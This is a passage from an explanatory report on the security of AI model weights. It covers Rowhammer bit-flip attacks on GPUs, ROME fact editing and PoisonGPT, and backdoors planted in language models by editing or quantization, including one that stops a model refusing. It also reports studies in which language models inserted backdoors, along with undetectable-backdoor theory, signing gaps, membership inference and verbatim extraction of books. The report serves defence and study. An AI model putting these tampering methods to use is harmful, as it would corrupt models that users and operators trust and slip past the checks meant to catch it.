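*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) made such combinations common by producing far more flips. Earlier GPU attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows, which they activated about as often as the rows next to the target. Hammering the adjacent rows harder hadn't worked because GPUs merge repeated requests from the same group of 32 threads, so many attempts to open a row counted as one. The team avoided this by spreading the requests over several groups. They also discovered that Target Row Refresh acts only about once in every 72 refresh commands, which allowed longer hammering patterns. Together, these changes raised the activation rate of the adjacent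 rows to as much as 6.6 times that of earlier attacks.

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB, ECC off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

These are estimates from a few banks on each card. For comparison, the best attacks on DDR4, a common type of main memory, reach about 550,000 flips per gigabyte. The paper's headline increase of up to 23,500 times over GPUHammer compares results from two different cards. When Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same cards, GPUThor produced 143 times as many flips on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. With ECC off, taking over an A6000 took nearly 22 hours with GPUHammer's patterns and just over a minute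 with GPUThor's.

With ECC off, the team counted 387 places on the four cards where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three did. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. The A6000 had 53 double flips, the A4500 had 15 and the A4000 had 13.

The researchers could test the attack with ECC on only on the A6000, which they owned. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says that the attack took control of the host with ECC enabled on all four cards, but the paper shows this only for the A6000. For the other three, the evidence that the attack would work is the pattern of flips with ECC off. That evidence is strong for the A5000, where double flips were nearly six times as common as on the A6000.

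On the A6000 with ECC on, hammering four banks for about a day each caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, roughly one an hour. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported one every two hours, based on an August version of the results that covered only one bank. Each of these errors stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. If a reset takes 18 minutes, the attacker can keep the card out of service for more than a fifth of the time. The card flags itself as defective and becomes eligible for replacement after nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours.

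The same four days of hammering produced one triple flip that ECC miscorrected without reporting an error. Changing a particular weight this way would therefore be very slow. Taking over the machine is more practical, because the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds after it detects a double flip, and an attacker's program can use a corrupted page table in that time. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this attack, which works only if the IOMMU is off. Using the one silent error, the team gained full control of the host computer even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable flips without crashing the card took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. An attacker who gets this far can change any weight in memory, however well ECC protects the weights themselves.

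### Cards that did not flip

The researchers also tried their attacks on other cards, without success.

| Memory | Cards with no flips | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | Laptop RTX 3080, A10, L4, L40, workstation cards of the Ada generation | GPUThor |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | GPUThor |
| GDDR6X and GDDR7 | Models not named | GeForge and GDDRHammer |
| HBM2 | A30 | GPUThor |
| HBM | A100 | GPUHammer |

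The server GPUs that run the largest models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so the successful attacks all concern smaller machines. The *GPUHammer* website says that the H100, a server GPU with a newer version of HBM, and the RTX 5090, which has GDDR7, are not currently affected. It says the likely reason is that their memory chips have built-in ECC, which hides single flips.

These cards may still be vulnerable. Before GPUThor, the A4000 and A4500 would also have looked almost safe, because GPUHammer's patterns caused only about 20 flips on each in four days. Researchers using test equipment to control HBM2 chips directly, rather than through a GPU, have flipped bits after about 20,000 activations. The weakest cells on the GPUThor cards needed about 12,300. The *GPUThor* paper suggests that the unaffected cards may use a different version of Target Row Refresh, which a more sophisticated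 pattern might get around.

The paper also warns that server GPUs from the A100 onwards use ECC of the same strength, so a triple flip could get past it there too. The Next Web rightly treats this as an open question for the A100, but an attacker would first have to produce flips on that card, which nobody in these studies has done.

### What the defences can do

In August 2026, Nvidia changed its advice to recommend ECC together with the IOMMU, and said not to treat ECC as a complete solution, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a research-computing network. In July 2025 it had said that turning on ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted by The Hacker News. Nvidia now also tells operators to monitor memory errors, review which customers share a GPU and use data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update can't fully fix the problem. According to OSG, Nvidia says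 that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. The *GPUThor* team got past the IOMMU with a silent error, so "limit" is the safer description.

ECC is still worth using. It defeated every GPU attack before GPUThor, and on the A6000 it turned a one-minute attack into one that takes days and risks crashing the card repeatedly. Operators then have a chance to notice the attack, because the card counts the errors it corrects and a sudden rise suggests that someone is hammering the memory. But the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, so an operator who rarely checks it could miss the rise.

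Checksums can catch flips that ECC misses. Because the weights shouldn't change while the model is in service, the operator can calculate a checksum, a short summary of the weights, at the start and compare it with a fresh one every minute or so. A GPU that reads 800 GB a second takes about 20 milliseconds to read a 16 GB model, plus the time for the calculation. Checking more often takes more GPU time but shortens the time a damaged model spends giving wrong answers.

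A simple sum is not enough against an attacker who knows how it works. Suppose the checksum adds up all the INT8 weights and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256. Flipping the top bit of one weight moves the total up or down by 128, so flipping the top bits of two weights changes it by 0 or 256 and leaves the remainder the same. A message authentication code, a checksum that also depends on a secret key, prevents this because an attacker without the key can't work out which changes would cancel out. The key has to be unpredictable, so this defence, like masking, depends on good random numbers.

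The *GPUBreach* paper says that integrity checks can easily detect altered weights. Such checks are a good defense against an attack like GPUHammer, but they don't help against the paper's own attack on cuBLAS, which left every weight correct. An attacker who can write anywhere in memory might also alter the checking program.

Other defences try to make each flip less harmful. The simplest is to reset any weight outside its layer's normal range to the nearest limit of that range. If no weight in a layer should exceed 1, the software would change a flipped weight of 32,768 to 1, which is still wrong but much closer to the correct value. This doesn't stop the single flips in *SBFA*, which keep the weight within the normal range.

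Training can also restrict the weights to two values, so a flip can only swap one for the other. In *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack*, He, Rakin and colleagues (2020) found that an attacker then needed about 19 times as many flips to ruin one small image classifier and 480 times as many for another. Two-valued weights usually make a model less accurate. Requiring more flips also protected models better when attackers could find only a few on a whole graphics card, and GPUThor finds up to one a second.

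A more lasting solution is to prevent the flips in the memory chip. One proposal, per-row activation counting, has the chip count how often each row opens and refresh its neighbours before they lose too much charge. Unlike Target Row Refresh, it keeps a count for every row, so an attacker can't use decoys to keep other rows from being tracked. Stronger error correction would also help, but it would use more memory and reduce speed. Both need new hardware, and owners can't replace GPU memory separately because it is soldered to the card.

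## Changing the stored model file

An attacker who can write to a model file can set any weight to any value without having to search for weak memory cells, and the file keeps its size and format. The attacker may be an insider, an intruder on a server, or a stranger who downloads an open model, edits it and uploads the result under another name.

### Replacing one fact

Each layer of a language model includes a feed-forward block, made of two matrices with a step similar to ReLU between them. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix, $W$, as a store of facts. The first part of the block turns a subject such as "Space Needle" into a list of numbers called the key. Multiplying the key by $W$ gives another list, the value, which encodes the model's information about the subject.

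To find out which layers matter, they scrambled the numbers that represent the subject, so that the model could no longer give the right answer. They then restored the model's internal states one at a time. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered on average almost half of the probability that the right answer had lost.

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one fact in one of these layers. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, an editor first records its key $k_*$, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name. A gradient search then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its idea of what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The search leaves the weights alone. The last step replaces $W$ with

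$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys for everything else in the store, which Meng and colleagues sample from Wikipedia text. The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is the correction required to store the new fact. $C$ measures how large the other keys' components are in each direction, and its inverse shifts the correction toward directions where those components are small.

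Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, and $W$ returns every key unchanged. Nine of the other keys are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1), so $C$ has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), which returns (1, 1), meaning Seattle. The attacker wants (1, −1), meaning Paris. The formula gives

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.2 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 1) now returns exactly (1, −1). The nine common keys return (1, −0.2) instead of (1, 0), a small error, while the rare key returns (0, −0.8) instead of (0, 1). A real model's keys have thousands of numbers, which makes it much easier to keep the correction from affecting other facts.

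Meng and colleagues used a method called ROME to insert 7,500 false statements, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The false answer became more likely than the true one in all but a handful of cases, and in 96 per cent of cases when they reworded the question. When they asked about similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more likely 75 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent before the edit. Ordinary retraining on the false statement lowered that figure to 40 per cent. A benchmark that asks thousands of unrelated questions is therefore unlikely to reveal a ROME edit.

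In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security used ROME to edit a copy of the open model GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company put the copy on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, under a name that resembled the original developer's.

### From a false fact to a backdoor

Anyone who asks the right question can discover a false fact, but a backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger also has to work in many different sentences. BadEdit, a 2024 method, adapted fact editing to insert backdoors. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, BadEdit needed only about 15 examples, worked on models of up to 13 billion parameters and survived later training. *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*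 (2025) used a single edit to make a model stop refusing requests when the input contains the trigger.

In these methods, a person chose the layer and worked out the update. In November 2026, two teams gave that job to a language model. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive model, to alter three small open models that judge whether a review is positive. Each edited model had to call positive reviews negative when the symbol § stood alone after the word "Sentiment:", and otherwise behave normally. DeepSeek Flash could inspect the weights and run tests on a GPU, but had no training tools and no advice on where to look.

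Its first attempts also reacted to similar strings such as "§§", which raised errors by 25 to 55 percentage points in the worst cases. After several revisions, the trigger worked on an average of 99.2 per cent of positive reviews across 18 sessions, and the worst errors on similar strings fell to about 4 points. A session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. One session changed only 6,144 weights, or 0.0005 per cent of the model.

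Average scores on general tests fell by at most 1.7 points, though one of the three models lost about 2.5 points in mathematics. Liu and colleagues also found that a rise in one kind of error could offset a fall in another. In one case, the edited model wrongly rejected 0.73 per cent more of the positive reviews and wrongly accepted 0.55 per cent fewer of the negative ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. They recommend counting the two kinds of error separately.

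Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave the editor even less to work with, as it could not run the target model and had no examples of the task. GPT-6 Astra still made a small Qwen model classify a news article as sport whenever the word "flag" followed it. The backdoor changed 0.02 per cent of the weights and worked on all 1,710 test articles, while normal accuracy fell from 94.8 to 94.5 per cent. Inserting a backdoor in a simple network that reads handwritten digits took six changed weights. Four other editors also succeeded on the digit network, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets.

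The language models in both studies had about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the backdoors changed only how the models classified text. But planting a backdoor clearly takes less skill than it used to. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a defence that uses only the edited weights to recognise fact edits, work out what they inserted and undo them. An attacker who knows the method can still look for an edit that leaves different traces.

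### Harmless until someone rounds it

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, with the weights rounded to fewer bits. Many different weights round to the same number, which lets an attacker hide a change.

Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request if three of its weights add up to less than 0.85. The weights 0.26, 0.27 and 0.28 add up to 0.81, so it refuses. Rounding to the nearest tenth changes each weight to 0.3, so they add up to 0.9 and the model complies.

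To build such a model, the attacker first trains it to misbehave and quantizes it. With simple rounding in steps of $s$, every weight $w$ that satisfies

$$\hat w - \frac{s}{2} \le w \le \hat w + \frac{s}{2}$$

rounds to the same value $\hat w$. The attacker then trains the full-precision model to behave well, and after each training step moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest edge. The published model passes its tests. Whoever rounds it gets the malicious version back.

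The backdoors that *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) planted in image classifiers worked on 0.4 to 22 per cent of pictures containing the trigger before quantization and on 94 to 100 per cent afterwards. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, the models never confused friend and enemy in the tests. After quantization, one model swapped the two in up to 85 per cent of cases, though the messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

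The most popular format for running language models on personal computers is GGUF, which llama.cpp and ollama use. Its "k-quant" types are harder to attack than methods with a fixed rounding step. They process weights in blocks of 256 and search for the scales that give the smallest rounding error, so changing one weight can alter how its neighbours round. The attacker therefore can't calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value.

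Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that approximate intervals were enough. They froze the weights that do most to set the scales and let each of the others move only between its original value and its rounded one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately for three kinds of misbehaviour:

| Version of the model | Code without known flaws | Harmless requests refused | Answers mentioning McDonald's |
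|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 71.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Attacked for 4-bit, full precision | 99.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| The same, as a 4-bit GGUF | 20.0% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| Attacked for 6-bit, full precision | 100.0% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| The same, as a 6-bit GGUF | 19.0% | 25.9% | 80.5% |

At full precision, the attacked model writes safer code than the original, which might persuade people to choose it. One set of weights could also target nine GGUF types at once, with weaker but still large effects on most of them. The attack worked only partly on GPTQ, another common quantization method. On a smaller model, GPTQ cut the share of secure code from 96 to 43 per cent, but the planted advertising hardly appeared. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) reports that other attacks work on GPTQ and on a third method, AWQ.

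Adding a little random noise to the weights before rounding pushes many of them out of their intervals. Egashira and colleagues restored normal code security this way, but the right amount of noise differed tenfold between two models, and too much made the model worse. Noise was much less effective against a newer attack that plants a few very large weights. In *ReQOR* (2026), it lowered that attack's success on an 8-bit Qwen model only from 96 to 79 per cent, while the paper's own repair method lowered it to zero. Whatever the defence, an operator should test the rounded file that will run. Such a test would have exposed all three kinds of misbehaviour in the table, but it could miss a model that also needs a trigger to misbehave.

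### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors escape every practical test. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than a power of the model's size.

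The first construction works with any model, provided the bank can only submit inputs and see answers. The company adds a part that checks whether some of the less important digits in an application are a valid digital signature on the rest. If they are, the model gives the answer the company wants. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature, so testing will not find one. This guarantee assumes only that one-way functions exist, as nearly all cryptography does. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature checker.

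The second construction survives even that inspection, but only for certain networks with one hidden layer. Such a network decides by the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

An honest company draws the lists $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the $w_i$. The dishonest company draws them from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden regularity. Adding the secret key to the input $x$ shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(\theta + \pi) = -\cos\theta$, every term changes sign, and so does the decision.

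Detecting the regularity would require solving lattice problems that experts believe are too hard for any computer, including a quantum one. The company tampers only with the random numbers, so it can use exactly the training data and program that the bank specified. The bank could prevent this tampering by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding a cryptographic proof that the company used them, but producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training.

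The theorem has important limits. Most modern networks train all their layers, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether the second kind of backdoor would survive such training. This backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also object that in the lattice-based version, an attacker without the key can find misleading inputs at least as powerful as those the key provides, so the key gives no real advantage. Their own backdoor works in deep networks and gives its owner an enormous advantage. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish its weights from weights without a backdoor. But the first layer must again consist of fixed random numbers, and the later layers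 must meet strict conditions. The key also has a different use, which is to find very different inputs that get almost the same output.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, backdoored models closer to those people use. They edited the last layers of trained image classifiers and covered the edit with random noise. On a standard set of pictures, the trigger worked at least 93 per cent of the time, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. Their proof of undetectability applies only when the backdoored model is compared with the original plus noise; anyone with a trusted copy of the original itself can see at once that the weights differ. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes a backdoor for language models, but it relies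 on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic tool that is still far too slow to use.

Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only mislabel training examples cannot create a backdoor of this strength. If a model can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can repeat the training and learn it too. But the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, which may be difficult. This limit does not apply to an attacker who writes to the weights directly.

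Some backdoors can be removed without anyone finding them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers, wrapping around at some maximum, and is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the program for $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then asks it for the sum of the two answers. The program never receives the original question, and the most common answer over many repetitions is almost certainly right. The method needs a task with a suitable mathematical structure, such as one where the true answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. Nobody has shown that recognising faces or answering questions in English has such a structure.

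### Files that run code

All these attacks change what the model computes. A model file can also harm the computer that opens it, even if the weights are good. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects. The instructions can include a call to any function on the machine, and opening the file runs them. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) mentions model files on Hugging Face that gave an outsider remote control of the computer when someone loaded them.

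The safetensors format removes this danger because its files contain the name, shape and number format of each matrix, followed by the raw numbers, so loading one runs no stored code. But a safetensors file can hold a ROME edit or any of the backdoors above as easily as a pickle can, because these attacks change only the numbers, and a scanner that looks for hidden code won't detect them.

The software used with the model file also remains a risk. In April 2026, two versions of lightning, a widely used training library, started stealing passwords and other credentials as soon as a program imported the library, whatever format the model was in.

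### Signing a list of hashes

A model usually comes as a directory with several weight files, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), settings and templates. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, applies the hashes and signatures described in the first section to the whole directory. The developer's software hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list and verifies the signature.

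Developers can sign model files with a key they keep or through Sigstore, a free signing service. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) describes how Sigstore checks the signer's login, issues a single-use certificate and records the signature in a public log. The developer has no long-term key to lose and can watch the log for signatures made in their name. This protects users even if an intruder gets into the site that hosts the files, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026.

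Nvidia signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators themselves still have to set up the check on downloaded models. Red Hat ships a tool that verifies the signature before the serving program starts, but only for jobs an operator has marked.

Some developers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) shows that an attacker can then change the templates, which control the text the model receives, without invalidating the signature. Signing everything and checking the signature each time the model runs would stop that attack.

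Quantization creates a larger gap, because the developer signs the full-precision weights and a volunteer often makes the smaller file that people run. The volunteer can sign it too, but that signature doesn't show that the file came from the developer's weights. A user could check by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, if the volunteer recorded every setting. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF collections and found none that recorded them all. The GGUF format has no field for the computer and compiler used, which can change how weights round. When Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings for four collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly, so the problem is mostly poor record-keeping.

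### When every check passes

Suppose an attacker publishes the Llama model from Egashira and colleagues' 4-bit experiment and signs it in their own name. A volunteer honestly converts it to GGUF, records every setting and signs the result. A user verifies both signatures, repeats the conversion and gets an identical file. Every check passes, and the signatures correctly identify who made each file, including the attacker, but the model still writes insecure code four times out of five.

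Even an honest developer's signature covers only the file, not the copy of the model loaded into memory. Stojaczyk and Tinoco, who work for a company that sells GPU monitoring, built a malicious Python library that waits until a program has loaded its model and switched it from training to inference mode, then makes a ROME edit directly in GPU memory. In their demonstration, the model gave a false account of the Moon landing while the file on disk stayed the same. Checking the file's signature, at startup or afterwards, would not have detected the edit.

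Repeatedly computing a checksum of the weights in memory can detect this edit, as well as bit flips. The operator has to compute the reference checksum from the signed file, on a machine without the malicious library. If the server computes it after the library has run, the reference checksum will match the edited weights and later checks will miss the edit.

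## What weights reveal about the training data

A checksum can show that nobody has altered a model's weights, but unaltered weights can still reveal their training data. If the contractor from the first section has copied the hospital's diagnostic model, they may be able to work out whether a given patient's record was in the training set, or even rebuild some of the records. If the model writes text, it may also repeat passages from the records word for word.

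### Was this record in the training set?

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on records of people with HIV, finding that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they have HIV.

A simple version of the attack uses the tendency of models to make smaller errors, measured as loss, on the examples they trained on. The attacker picks a threshold and guesses that every record with a loss below it was in the training set. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on an image classifier and were right about 60 per cent of the time. But among the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48 per cent were in the training set. Many of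 the others were easy pictures that any model would get right.

Their own attack, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, allows for how easy each record is. The attacker trains a few hundred "shadow models" on similar data, half of them with the record and half without. For each one, the attacker notes the probability $p$ that it gives to the correct answer and converts this to $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker then does the same for the stolen model and computes

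$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

The top line is the height at $\phi$ of the bell curve for models trained with the record, and the bottom line is the height at $\phi$ of the curve for models trained without it. Each group has its own average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$.

Suppose $\phi$ averages 4 when the record is in the training set and 1 when it isn't, with a spread of 1 in both cases. If the stolen model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.97, $\phi$ is about 3.48 and $\Lambda$ is about 19, which is strong evidence that the record was in the training set. For an easy record, the averages might be 3.6 and 3.4, and the same probability would give a $\Lambda$ of almost exactly 1, which is almost no evidence either way.

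Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack should be judged by how many members it finds while making very few false accusations. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly names. With 256 shadow models, they measured:

| Training data | LiRA, 0.1% false positives | LiRA, 0.001% false positives | Simple attack, 0.1% false positives |
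|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (pictures, 10 categories) | 8.4% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (pictures, 100 categories) | 27.6% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia text) | 1.4% | 0.09% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker testing 10,000 members of the training set and 10,000 non-members would correctly flag 840 members and wrongly flag 10 non-members. The attack is much less useful when members are rare. In a list of a million people that included 1,000 members, it would flag 84 members and about 1,000 non-members.

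*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success is strongly related to the ratio between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. A developer can therefore use this ratio to estimate the risk without running the attack, but it is only a guide. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models did better on new pictures than their models for ImageNet, a larger picture collection, yet were easier to attack at low false-positive rates.

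According to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), LiRA is still the standard for high-precision attacks but is hard to use on a large scale because it needs hundreds of shadow models. Few attackers could afford to train even one shadow model for a language model that cost $78 million. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that LiRA can succeed against pre-trained language models, so their size alone does not protect the training data.

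### What the weights add to the answers

Researchers disagree about how much access to a model's weights helps with membership inference, which is determining whether a given example was in the training data. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, concluded that the best possible attack depends only on the loss, so someone who can query the model does as well as someone who has the weights. Their proof relied on assumptions about how training distributes the weights. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that the best attack does need the weights when the model is trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Their attack uses the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss around the trained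 weights.

Such methods may add little in practice, since *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* describes black-box attacks as nearly as effective. A thief benefits more from escaping the operator's controls, such as rounded probabilities and query limits, and can test millions of records unnoticed.

### Rebuilding training examples

Membership inference requires a candidate record to test, but reconstruction does not. Haim and colleagues demonstrated it on small image classifiers in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022). Their attack applies to a network that sorts inputs into two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, by the sign of its output $\Phi(\theta; x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. If training continues long after the network classifies every example correctly, the weights approach a state, up to an overall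 scale, in which

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ lists how much the output for training example $x_i$ would change if each weight rose slightly. The number $\lambda_i$ measures how much that example contributes. It is zero for all examples except those on the margin, whose outputs are closest to the boundary between the classes.

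In the simplest case, the network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the gradient is the example itself. Suppose the only training example is (3, 4), labelled +1, and the trained network outputs exactly 1 for it. The weights are then (0.12, 0.16), which is the example divided by 25. A thief can recover the example by dividing the weights by the sum of their squares, 0.04, which gives (3, 4).

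For a larger network, the attacker has to search. The attacker starts with random pictures and random values of $\lambda_i$, computes the right-hand side of the equation, and adjusts the pictures and values until the result matches the stolen weights. Each weight provides one equation. Five hundred colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels contain about 1.5 million unknown numbers, so a network with more weights than that may provide enough equations. The search works better with more candidate pictures than the attacker hopes to recover. Haim and colleagues used twice as many, according to *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025).

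The attack can recover only the examples on the margin, because the others contribute no term to the equation. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) explains that the theory also assumes very small training steps and a homogeneous network. In such a network, multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. A later version of the attack, by Loo and colleagues, also needs the weights from before training, which a thief who copies only the finished file would not have.

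*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that, for certain networks with one hidden layer, different training sets can satisfy the same equation. In the small example above, the weights (0.12, 0.16) fit the single training example (3, 4), but they fit the pair (−1, 7) and (7, 1) equally well. Both points give an output of 1, and their average is (3, 4). The proof splits every training example into two points this way, and the two can be any distance apart. An attacker who knows nothing else about the data can't tell which set is real. But attackers often know what kind of data was used. If it was photographs of faces, they can reject any solution that doesn't look like a face.

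### Extracting text word for word

Language models can leak training data more directly, because they produce text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For a passage $z$ of 100 tokens, this is

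$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent, $p_z$ is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 per cent. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if $p_z$ was at least 0.1 per cent. They repeated the test every ten characters until they reached the end of the book.

Someone with the weights can calculate $p_z$ by running the passage through the model once. A customer who sees only the model's answers would need an average of about 1,000 attempts to get a passage with a $p_z$ of 0.1 per cent.

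To check that they were not counting lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues also tested a novel published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of $10^{-13}$ per cent.

The results varied enormously between models and books. The table gives the share of each book that lies within a 50-token continuation at or above each probability:

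| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Models of similar size can also differ widely in how much they memorise. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B. A low average does not rule out extensive memorisation of particular books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of *1984*.

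Cooper and colleagues then tried to recover a whole book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue from its own output, adding a chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. It produced a nearly exact copy of the first *Harry Potter* book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, and the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books.

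The tests probably underestimate memorisation, because longer prompts extract more text. Prompts of 50 tokens could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, and prompts of 800 tokens nearly 80 per cent. But the passages that several companies' models had memorised were often famous quotations that appear on many websites. A model is probably less likely to reproduce a medical note word for word if the note appears only once in the training data, though these experiments did not test that.

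### Limiting what any record can change

Differentially private training is the one defence against all three attacks that comes with a proof. It limits how much any single record can affect the finished weights. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ by one record, and let $M$ be the training method, which includes some randomness. The method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible finished models,

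$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

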